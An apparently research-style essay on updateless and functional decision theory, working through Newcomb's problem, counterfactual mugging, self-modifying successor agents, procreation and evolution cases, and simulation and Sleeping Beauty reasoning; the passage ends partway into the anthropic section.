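# How agents that choose policies behave at creation: limited knowledge, self-location, priors and binding commitments

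## Choosing a policy before knowing the situation

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Most of the field concerns single actions, which the agent chooses using everything it has learned so far. A smaller body of work concerns policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. This work goes back at least to the philosopher David Gauthier in the 1990s, and since 2009 it has grown on the internet forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Its central claim is that an agent should follow whichever policy was best according to the probabilities it held before observing anything, even after its observations have changed those probabilities.

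If that is right, much depends on what the agent knew at the start. An agent at its creation has observed nothing. It may not know what kind of world it is in, which of several copies it is, or that anyone will ever try to predict it. Yet one option is to judge everything it does afterwards from the standpoint of what it knew then.

### Actions and policies

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome (dollars will stand in for it here), and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. A ticket with one chance in four of winning $100 has an expected value of $25. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule in a form that leaves room for rival theories:

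EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an action, x is everything the agent has observed, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The term P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent, having observed x, did a. The arrow stands for this "would", and theories differ over what it means when someone else has predicted the action.

There is a second choice to make, which concerns x. The agent can maximise in either of two ways:

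- by the posterior: choose the action a with the highest E[U | a, x];
- by the prior: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | π], then do π(x), the action that π assigns to the actual observation.

E stands for expected value and the bar for "given", whose meaning differs between theories. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before taking any observation into account, and the posterior is the set it holds after conditioning on what it has seen. An agent that evaluates its options using the posterior is called updateful, and one that uses the prior is called updateless.

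The second label misleads people. An updateless agent does not ignore what it sees. "Carry an umbrella if the sky is dark" is a policy, usually a better one than "always" or "never", and an agent that follows it responds to the sky like anybody else. In ordinary life the two procedures recommend the same things, and it is easy to see why. Suppose that the chance of observing x does not depend on the policy, and that the payoff after x depends only on what the policy prescribes at x. Then

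E[U | π] = Σ P(x) × E[U | x, π(x)]

and the agent can maximise each term of the sum separately, which is exactly what conditioning on x amounts to. When either supposition fails, the two procedures can come apart. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that the advantage then runs one way: an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions, since conditioning is itself a policy, while the reverse does not hold.

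### Newcomb's problem

The oldest test case, published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, involves no observation, so it isolates the disagreement about "would". An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor, right 99% of the time in the past, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box, and she has already left.

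Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her choice cannot change the contents of the box. If p is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes whatever the value of p. In the notation of causal models, she maximizes E[U | do(a), x], where "do" means setting the action from outside, as an experimenter would, so that it carries no information about its own causes.

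Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome, evaluating each action by plain conditioning, E[U | a, x]. Learning that she had one-boxed would make the million 99% likely, for an expected $990,000. Learning that she had two-boxed would make it only 1% likely, for an expected $10,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000 in total, so she takes one box.

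EDT agents get rich here, but the same reasoning serves them badly elsewhere. In the smoking lesion problem, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, and gives up $1,000 for no protection whatever. (There are refinements of EDT that smoke, but as Yudkowsky and Soares note, they also two-box.)

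### When the observation comes first

CDT and EDT agents both fail in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so a CDT agent keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it, because it already knows it is safe, and being $1,000 poorer would simply be bad news. Both agents can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

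We can instead compare the expected losses of the two policies. If the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction, an agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 in expectation, while one who would refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The sum over separate observations no longer works, because the chance of ever observing the city is 99% for an agent who would pay and 1% for one who would refuse.

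Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, the agent uses its prior to compare policies, picks the best, and does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made, which here means paying the driver. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as doing what one's earlier self would have committed to do, even if it never actually did so. According to Soares and Fallenstein, UDT also has the agent treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, which is the same wherever that algorithm runs.

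Comparing whole policies also matters. Suppose someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays only if it would have made the same choice on the other result. If the agent considers heads alone, and expects that it would have chosen $10 on tails, it will choose $10 on heads. An agent that compares all four policies chooses $20 on both results.

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure without the rescue. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the million and can take it alone or with the $1,000 in the other box.

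CDT and EDT agents take both boxes because they can already see the contents, so their action neither changes the contents nor provides evidence about them. The policy of always two-boxing has expected winnings of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The policy of one-boxing when the large box is full, and taking the $1,000 when it is empty, has expected winnings of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains why an accurate predictor must forecast how the agent's policy responds to seeing particular contents. If she forecast only whether the agent would take one box or two, an agent could falsify any forecast by one-boxing exactly when the large box is empty.

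Yudkowsky and Soares regard this problem as equivalent to the hitchhiker's, and think it odd to pay the driver but take both boxes. They also observe that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-box if warned in advance, and that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold. But in a review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that two-boxing is the rational choice here because it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that most people who choose rationally in this case will leave poorer than those who do not. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to assess a pattern of behaviour by how well it pays, or a choice by what it achieves in the situation the agent is actually in.

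In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts it. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators working on the same sum give the same answer, although neither affects the other. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator, whereas a lesion computes nothing. So an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because she imagines the prediction changing along with her choice. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, because she does not imagine the lesion changing.

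The relation matters most between copies. Suppose two identical programs each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to her twin's cooperating. She expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so she defects. An FDT agent considers only the cases where the outputs match, so she cooperates to get 2 rather than 1.

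MacDermott and colleagues analyse FDT as a compound of updatelessness with this logical notion of dependence. In their notation the agent maximises E[U | do(π)], with no x in it, in a model where changing one's policy also changes the policy of anything that runs the same code. To separate the ingredients they define every combination:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
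| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, every updateful agent takes both boxes and every updateless agent takes one, whatever notion of dependence it uses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only the two causal agents defect, one updateful and one updateless.

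*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use actions in the 2017 paper for simplicity, but say they prefer the version with policies. Neither paper has a worked-out account of what would follow if an algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return, which is logically impossible. Levinstein and Soares name this as the main conceptual problem for the theory.

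### Paying for a coin that has already landed

In the transparent problem, the one-boxer nearly always leaves with a million dollars. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent must decide whether to pay even though it knows it will get nothing in return. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. Omega now asks the agent for $100.

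This agent loses nothing by refusing. The game will never recur, and the agent could not have committed to paying beforehand because it first heard of Omega after the toss. But the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing has an expected value of zero. The chance of seeing tails here is one half under either policy, but the simple sum fails because the payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails. An updateless agent pays, while an updateful one conditions on tails and keeps its $100.

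Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they consider equivalent to the case with Omega, which can look like a trick. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoffs reward him for answering honestly. If Alice draws low and shows the card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, and Bob is good at reasoning about her, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 each time she draws high. This policy loses her 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents a game. She therefore does better on average by never showing, even though this means losing 25 cents on a low card when she could have lost nothing.

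### What the agent knows at time 0

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum post of July 2009, starts from the question of where the two probabilities of 0.5 behind the figure of $4,950 come from. Someone who hears about the game now gives each side of the coin 0.5. But the agent in front of Omega has learned that the coin fell tails, so it gives heads probability 0. The calculation must therefore use the probabilities of some moment other than the moment of payment. This report calls the moment whose knowledge is used to judge the policy time 0, whether that moment is real or hypothetical. A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected value under the probabilities of time 0.

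If the agent assigns heads probability q at time 0, the policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars. This is positive whenever q exceeds 100/10,100, or just under 1%. An agent that knows at time 0 that the coin landed tails has q = 0 and should refuse, even if it is updateless.

Textbook problems specify the agent's prior implicitly. The reader is told that the coin is fair, that Omega is honest and that the prediction is reliable, and the agent is assumed to have exactly these beliefs as its prior. A real agent has no particular reason at its creation to expect Omega or coins. It has to learn by observation that the predictor exists and is honest, just as it learns by observation that the coin landed tails. It therefore needs a reason to keep the first discovery when it evaluates policies but set aside the second. The textbook answer is that the first is part of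 the problem description, which does not help an agent that was never given one.

To be consistent, the agent should choose its policy as if it had not yet learned either that it would meet Omega or that the coin would land tails. From that position, paying may be worth less than $4,950. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet one of the two, and No-mega with probability r, then paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − r) and refusing is worth $10,000 × r, so refusing is the better policy once r exceeds about one third. Other commenters objected that an agent facing Omega knows which of the two it has met. But it knows this only by updating, and updating on tails in the same way would lead it to keep the $100.

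Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. In theory, the prior contains all the possibilities, but an agent that is a small part of its own world cannot represent them all and will have to think of new ones as it goes.

An agent that wants to act on its best policy first has to decide when that policy is fixed. Creation is the obvious date, but Soares and Fallenstein describe predictors who work from an agent's original source code, and such a prediction may already exist before the agent has decided anything. The agent may not know who is choosing, either. If Omega predicts by running a copy, the copy sees what the agent sees, and the agent handing over $100 may be the copy. The agent also needs a source for its prior, and if it keeps judging by that prior, it may find it hard to learn anything from a long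 series of muggings. It has to decide how much to think before choosing, too. If a distant digit of pi replaced the coin, a new agent with enough computing power could work out the result before it settled on a policy, and there would be no gamble left to assess. Even if the agent concludes at time 0 that it should pay, it will have seen how the coin fell by the time it meets Omega, and it will still have to ask whether a conclusion reached in ignorance binds it.

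## Predictions made before and after the agent exists

Suppose an agent can rewrite its decision procedure when it is created, using the theory it starts with to decide what to become. CDT and EDT agents would both do so, because both foresee that they will do badly in some problems with predictors. But not every agent would turn itself into a good chooser of policies, so the starting theory can still matter. The result depends on where the predictor gets her information and on what the agent already knows.

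### One agent, two predictors

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem twice, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a different predictor each time, each of whom is right 99% of the time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the first predictor, who read the agent's genes before it was born and used them to decide whether to fill her opaque box. The second predictor will scan the agent's code the day after its creation and then decide whether to fill hers. The agent knows all this when it is created and can fix in advance how it will choose in each game.

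A CDT agent considers what each way of rewriting itself would cause. The second predictor hasn't scanned the agent yet, so if it commits to one-boxing against her, she will probably fill the box. That commitment is worth $990,000, while a commitment to take both boxes would be worth $11,000. But nothing the agent does now can change what the first predictor read in its genes, so committing to two-boxing against her is worth $1,000 more whether or not her box is full. The agent therefore commits to one-boxing against the second predictor and two-boxing against the first.

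An EDT agent treats a commitment to one-box as good news about its genes, just as it does about the scan, so it commits to one-boxing in both games. If the predictors remain as accurate as they have been, it will collect $1,980,000 on average, compared with $1,001,000 for the CDT agent.

An FDT agent's choice when facing the first predictor depends on how she used the genes. If she worked out from them which decision procedure the agent would run and what it would return, she and the agent are computing the same thing, so the agent takes one box. If she only noticed that carriers of some gene tend to be one-boxers, the gene is like the smoking lesion, and the agent takes both boxes.

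The EDT agent commits to one-boxing because it does not know what is in the gene-reader's box. If somebody tells it at its creation that the box is full, committing to one-box no longer gives it evidence about the contents, so it will commit to taking both. EDT agents therefore have a cut-off too, but theirs depends on what they already know, while a CDT agent's depends on what it can still affect. Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's.

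### The successor and its cut-off date

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that could rewrite itself at time t would make itself choose, from then on, whatever would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. They show how much the timing matters with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, in which each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, somebody copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the two play at time 4. At time 1 the agent makes itself a cooperator, because this will cause both copies to cooperate. If it doesn't do so then, each copy leaves itself unchanged at time 3, because its decision can no longer affect the other copy. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, and its choice differs only because it traces the effects from a later moment.

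Forum writers call the rewritten agent "Son of CDT". *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how this agent behaves in Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if Omega examined the successor itself, but takes both if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out from that what successor it would build and how the successor would choose.

A CDT agent would write such an exception into its successor, rather than simply write a one-boxer, because of the extra $1,000. By its calculation, whenever it can no longer influence a prediction, the successor can take the second box at no cost.

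Arbital adds that any further agents the successor builds will keep the original cut-off, which makes sense by the successor's own standard. A later date would lose the million from predictors who scanned the successor between the two dates, and an earlier one would lose $1,000 with each predictor who had finished before the first rewriting.

However, whether a prediction counts as made before the agent exists depends on what causes it, not on when it is made. A third predictor might obtain the agent's genes before its birth and use only those genes to make her forecast ten years from now. Her box is still empty when the agent commits, but the agent commits to taking both boxes because nothing it does will change the genes she uses.

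Soares and Fallenstein describe a nastier version, the Retro Blackmail problem. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. She can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million to stop it, and she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. The system can rewrite itself after she gets the code but before she decides, and she allows for this in her prediction.

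If the original code would lead the system to use this opportunity to commit to refusing, the researcher would work that out and leave the system alone. A CDT agent, however, treats her conclusion about the old code as independent of anything it does now. If she expects payment, the virus is coming, and a commitment to refuse would turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. If she expects refusal, there will be no virus and the commitment will do nothing. The agent therefore concludes that the commitment can only hurt it, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid having the commitment installed.

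This weakness matters more for a program than for a person, because a program's code exists before anybody runs it. The people best placed to predict the program are those who have its code, including its designers and anyone who has copied or stolen it. They can all use information that the program's first self-modification comes too late to affect.

### A standpoint before birth

In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues consider judging the policy from a moment before the agent's creation. From any standpoint after the agent's birth, they say, the best policy against the gene-reader under CDT is still to take both boxes. But one could in principle take a standpoint before the birth and imagine the agent intervening on its own genes. The one-boxing genes would then cause the predictor to fill the box, so one-boxing would be the best policy.

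So for a CDT agent, "the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to" depends on the date of the commitment. An EDT agent one-boxes from either standpoint, as long as it has not learned what the predictor found. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by using the evidential version of ex ante value throughout. They point out that this agrees with the causal version if the value is assessed from a time early enough that every link between the agent's choice and the world is causal.

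The problem with going back that far is that no agent exists yet to make the choice. A parent or an engineer could make it instead. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that people who compare the lifetime winnings of FDT and CDT agents are in effect asking which decision rule an engineer should install. He adds that the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody wants to punish FDT agents by offering them bad options and CDT agents good ones, a wise engineer will not build an FDT agent.

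The engineer can also choose to build nothing, an option the agent doesn't have when it asks its own question. An agent that reasons from a standpoint before its creation has to count its own existence among the outcomes its policy might affect.

### When the prediction decides who is born

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong post, describes a prediction that determines only whether the agent exists. Omega shows the agent two boxes with $100 in each and lets it take either both or just Box B. The choice has no other consequences. Omega also reveals that a god called Prometheus created the agent. Prometheus looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only the people he expected to take Box B alone. His foresight was very good, though not perfect.

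Suppose that he was right 99% of the time, and let D be the amount in dollars by which the agent prefers its life, before any winnings, to never having existed. Judged from before the creation, the two policies are worth

- Box B only: 0.99 × (D + 100)
- both boxes: 0.01 × (D + 200)

and the first is larger unless D is below about −$99. Almost anyone who is glad to be alive should leave $100 on the table.

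An agent that commits itself at its creation will not see it this way, even if it is an EDT agent. When the gene-reader filled a box, the agent did not yet know what it had won. Here, it already knows that Prometheus chose its blueprint, because it exists, so committing to take only Box B gives it no further evidence of that. CDT and EDT agents will therefore both commit to taking both boxes, and only an agent that uses a prior in which its own existence was still uncertain will take one. One commenter argued that embryos cannot think, so anyone able to consider the problem has already passed the filter.

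Another commenter proposed a version with higher stakes, in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for each one who takes the money. The commenter said he would take the money, since he already knew which sort of person he was. The reasoning is the same as in the two-box case with $100, but far fewer people will be tempted to resist it here.

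One participant argued that an agent should not update on the fact that it exists, because no counterpart of the agent ever observes its own non-existence, so the updates "can't possibly make sense in aggregate". In the transparent Newcomb problem, a policy says what to do on seeing a full box and what to do on seeing an empty one, and somebody might see either. Here the equivalent of the empty box is non-existence, which nobody can observe. This could be a reason to distrust the updating, since the evidence could only ever point one way, but it could equally show that the updating is harmless, since the people who would have lost by it do not exist.

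I think the better reading depends on what the agent cares about. The post's author raises this too, distinguishing ceasing to exist from never having existed and saying that some people mind only the first. Someone who thinks her life with $100 is exactly as good as never having lived has a D of −100, and for her the policy of taking both boxes is better by a dollar. An impartial agent might reach the same position if Prometheus replaces every blueprint he rejects with one for an equally happy person, since it makes no difference to such an agent which of them gets to live. The argument for taking one box therefore needs both updatelessness and a utility function that puts non-existence on the same scale as the agent's life, and low enough on that scale.

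### Evolution as the predictor

The post then replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which it calls Azathoth. People exist because their ancestors' genes were good at producing descendants. The post argues that if one should take a single box in order to have been born, one should also try to have as many children as possible, which in some situations would mean cheating or worse. The author did not want to accept this conclusion and asked readers to refute it.

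Most participants denied that evolution predicts anything, because it contains no model of the person now deciding and has only kept the genes of people who reproduced. On this view, the case has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Genes may affect both a person's wish for children and her chance of having been born, but her decision does not affect what happened to her ancestors. Another participant objected that a lesion only gives someone an urge, which she can notice and set aside, whereas the genes here influence the decision itself. Even so, someone who decides on the basis of an argument about acausal bargains is not using the same procedure as her ancestors, since none of them had heard the argument.

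These replies seem to me sufficient for an FDT agent, but they do not help an agent that combines EDT with updatelessness. Under a prior that leaves the agent's existence open, wanting many children is correlated with having ancestors who had many children, and this theory requires only a correlation. The author made a similar point with an Omega who predicts nothing, but finds the past player most like the present one and fills the box if that player took only one box. If a one-boxer accepts that case, it is hard to see why she should object that evolution has no foresight.

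One commenter argued that even if there is a 95% chance that people choose as their parents did, someone who exists knows for certain that her parents reproduced. The figurative million is therefore already in the box, and she can take the extra $1,000 as well. But this is the familiar updateful argument, and someone noted in reply that it would also have her take both boxes in the ordinary transparent Newcomb problem.

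The author later thought that parents would have made a better example than evolution. A couple may have good reason to expect their child to turn out a certain way, and may be unwilling to have the child otherwise. A child who accepted the argument would then be obliged to behave as they expected, however repugnant that behaviour was. The author also saw this as a "truly marvelous hack" for building an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions.

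### Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT with a case that also involves a parent. An agent is wondering whether to have children. She is sure that having them would make her life miserable, but she values existing very highly, even in misery. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life with children 60, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that her father used the same procedure on the same question, and assume that otherwise he would have had her anyway. An FDT agent compares the results of the procedure's two possible outputs. If it returns "have children", she exists and is miserable, which is worth 60. If it returns "don't", she exists only if her father decided in some other way, so the expected value is 100 × (1 − p). She therefore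 has children if p is greater than 0.4.

A CDT agent in the same position treats her father's decision as already made and chooses a life worth 100 over one worth 60. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents in this case.

Some people have replied that the case is impossible. One commenter under Schwarz's post points out that the father would have needed the same reason to procreate, and so would his father, and so on back to some first ancestor whose existence was not in question. That ancestor would have chosen not to have children, so no descendants would exist to face the problem. A commenter in 2022 similarly objected that if the father's own existence did not depend on his choice, he faced a different problem and his decision is no evidence about hers.

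Schwarz answered that he had only said the agent has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. I think this is enough. If the first ancestor wrongly believed that his own father had faced the same choice, he would have had children for the same reason as everybody after him. The regress shows that somebody in the family was mistaken, but it doesn't rule out such a family.

A different complaint is that the comparison is unfair because, as another commenter noted, the father follows FDT whatever his daughter does. A CDT daughter therefore chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT daughter's policy decides between a bad life and probably none. The comparison is more even if the father follows the same theory as his daughter. With p at 0.8, FDT daughters then exist and score 60. CDT daughters score 100 when they exist, but their fathers usually decline to have them,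 so they exist only a fifth of the time and the policy is worth 20. The CDT daughters who exist would still be happier than any of the FDT daughters, but there would be fewer of them.

*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a late instalment in a long forum dispute, gives no weight to the charge of unfairness. It argues that if somebody rigs the world so that rational people get worse payoffs, that is no argument against being rational. Schwarz's preferred test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. That test counts only people who exist, whereas evaluating policies by a prior also counts people who might have existed. We cannot determine which to use by calculating within the example.

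*Defending Functional Decision Theory* defends the theory in predictor cases by saying that the predictor ran a model of the agent's decision procedure, so the model had already "decided" whatever the agent decides. A father thinking about his own life, however, is not modelling his daughter. Her reasoning applies to him only if he used the same procedure to answer the same question, and people seldom have much reason to believe that their parents did. If p is low, an FDT agent would choose the childless life, as anyone else would.

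### Whether anyone would convert

So CDT and EDT agents would not turn themselves into UDT agents when they were created. A CDT agent would build Son of CDT. An EDT agent would commit to the policies that looked best given what it knew then, including that it existed. Each would ignore some later observations when judging its policies, but would still treat what was already settled at its creation as fixed.

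Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if an agent using it to choose its future decision procedure would choose that same theory. Soares and Fallenstein take the term from Brian Skyrms (1982) and Christopher Meacham (2010). CDT is not self-recommending, because in the prisoner's dilemma with a future copy, the agent gets 1 if it remains a CDT agent and 2 if it changes.

UDT seems like it should pass. Suppose that a UDT agent's payoff depends only on what it would do on each observation, and that π is the best policy by its prior. Whatever it observes later, it will evaluate the policies by the same prior and choose π again. Replacing its decision procedure could at most make it follow a different policy, which would be no better by that prior, so it has nothing to gain from the change.

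This argument is a sketch for a simple setting. A general theorem would have to cover people who might respond to an agent's decision procedure itself and not only to its actions, like Schwarz's punisher of FDT agents. It would also need the missing account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output. Wei Dai (2023) still lists this as an open problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, along with UDT's assumption that an agent has access to its own source code, which humans do not have. Without a precise statement of UDT, nobody can prove that a UDT agent would always keep using it.

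Dai also lists a problem case, "2TDT-1CDT", in which CDT agents do better than TDT or UDT agents. TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT. The population is mostly TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents among them. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's type.

Suppose there are three agents, two policy agents and one CDT agent, with the standard payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A policy agent is equally likely to meet the other policy agent or the CDT agent, who always defects. If both policy agents cooperate, each can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. If both defect, each gets 1 whomever it meets, so they cooperate. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator and gets 5.

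If the CDT agent became a policy agent, all three agents would cooperate and it would get 3, which is 2 less than it gets now. The other two would benefit, because their expected payoff would rise from 1.5 to 3. The same problem arises in a large population. If a fraction f of the population are CDT agents, the policy agents cooperate as long as 3 × (1 − f) is more than 1, or f is below two thirds. Up to that point, a policy agent expects 3 × (1 − f) and a CDT agent expects 5 × (1 − f) + f, which is always more.

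One commenter under Dai's post did not consider this a serious problem for UDT, arguing that it always helps if others believe your choice is tied to theirs when you know it is not, just as it helps to know that you can cheat undetected. Another compared the CDT agent to a rock in the game of chicken. Any sane driver swerves for a rock, so the rock "wins", and no decision theory can change that. Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory. He is puzzled that a CDT agent may have what looks like a good reason not to become more like a UDT agent, and he asks on what basis one could then call UDT a clear advance.

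The same commenter suggested that an agent could convert without cooperating. The commenter was developing a theory of learning agents in which each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group can guarantee itself a deal. An agent that lowered its demands slowly might go on defecting while the other two settled on cooperation, so a CDT agent could adopt this theory without losing anything. But if all three lowered their demands at very different speeds, they might all end up defecting.

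The policy agents have no reason to change either. If one of them considers becoming a CDT agent, it expects the other to reach the same conclusion, in which case all three will defect and it will get 1 instead of 1.5. Each agent in this population therefore has reason to keep the theory it was created with, so we can't tell which theory is better by checking whether its agents would keep it. But an agent that did not yet know which of the three it was going to be would prefer that all of them be policy agents, because three policy agents would get 3 each, while the mixed group averages about 2.67 per agent.

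## Beliefs about which copy one is

A CDT agent's reason for taking both boxes from the gene-reader assumes that the agent has been born. Suppose the gene-reader made her prediction by simulating the agent facing the boxes, in enough detail that the simulated agent has the same thoughts. Then one copy of the agent considers the boxes inside the simulation, before she has filled either box, and another considers them outside it, afterwards. A newly created agent facing two boxes can't tell which copy it is. Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others have suggested that this uncertainty should lead even a CDT agent to take one box, without any prior commitment.

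### The simulation argument

Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when the simulated agent takes one box, and the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs it $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, one-boxing is better by

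0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The two probabilities need not be equal. At these stakes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the agent thinks the probability that it is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001.

This is ordinary causal reasoning. Unlike an FDT agent, the agent here thinks it can change either its physical choice or the prediction but not both, and doesn't know which.

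The argument assumes that a simulated copy cares about the real agent's money. Cooper and colleagues attach utility to the final outcome, so every copy wants the same thing. A copy that cared only about itself would have no reason to enrich the original. At the usual stakes and with equal credences, the copy only has to value a dollar for the original more than a tenth of a cent for itself. With smaller prizes, it may have to care nearly as much about the original as about itself.

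The same reasoning can make a CDT agent pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, Omega checks whether the agent would have paid by running a simulation in which the agent is told that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is then either the original after tails or the simulation after heads, and each result of the coin produces exactly one such agent. Paying costs $100 in the first case and causes a gain of $10,000 in the second, so it is worth $4,950 on average. A UDT agent gets the same figure from its prior, but the CDT agent gets it while conditioning on everything it has seen, because hearing "tails" no longer shows that the coin landed tails.

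Many predictors do not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction, on the grounds that whether something counts as a copy of the agent should depend only on how it behaves. If a forecast is certain to match the agent's choice, the agent would treat the forecast as another instance of itself. This is much harder to accept, because although an agent may reasonably wonder whether it is a simulation with the same thoughts, the forecast could be a tick in a notebook, which has no thoughts.

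### Sleeping Beauty and the unreliable predictor

When the predictor is fallible, the agent has to decide how likely it is that a simulation exists, and how to do this has long been disputed. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Between the two wakings, they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. She knows the arrangement, but when she wakes she can't tell which waking it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

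Halfers answer one half, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Both answers extend to other problems. Under halfing, an agent keeps its prior probability for each course of events and divides it evenly among the copies of itself that the course of events contains. Under generalised thirding, which also goes by the name of the self-indication assumption, the agent's credence in being in some situation is proportional to the expected number of copies in that situation. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes the controversy as still open. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as who or when one is.)

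Cooper and colleagues show how the dispute carries over to a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Suppose she tosses a coin. On heads she simulates no one and decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the box full 75% of the time, and a two-boxer 25%. One agent faces the boxes after heads and two do after tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4 under halfing and 1/3 under thirding.

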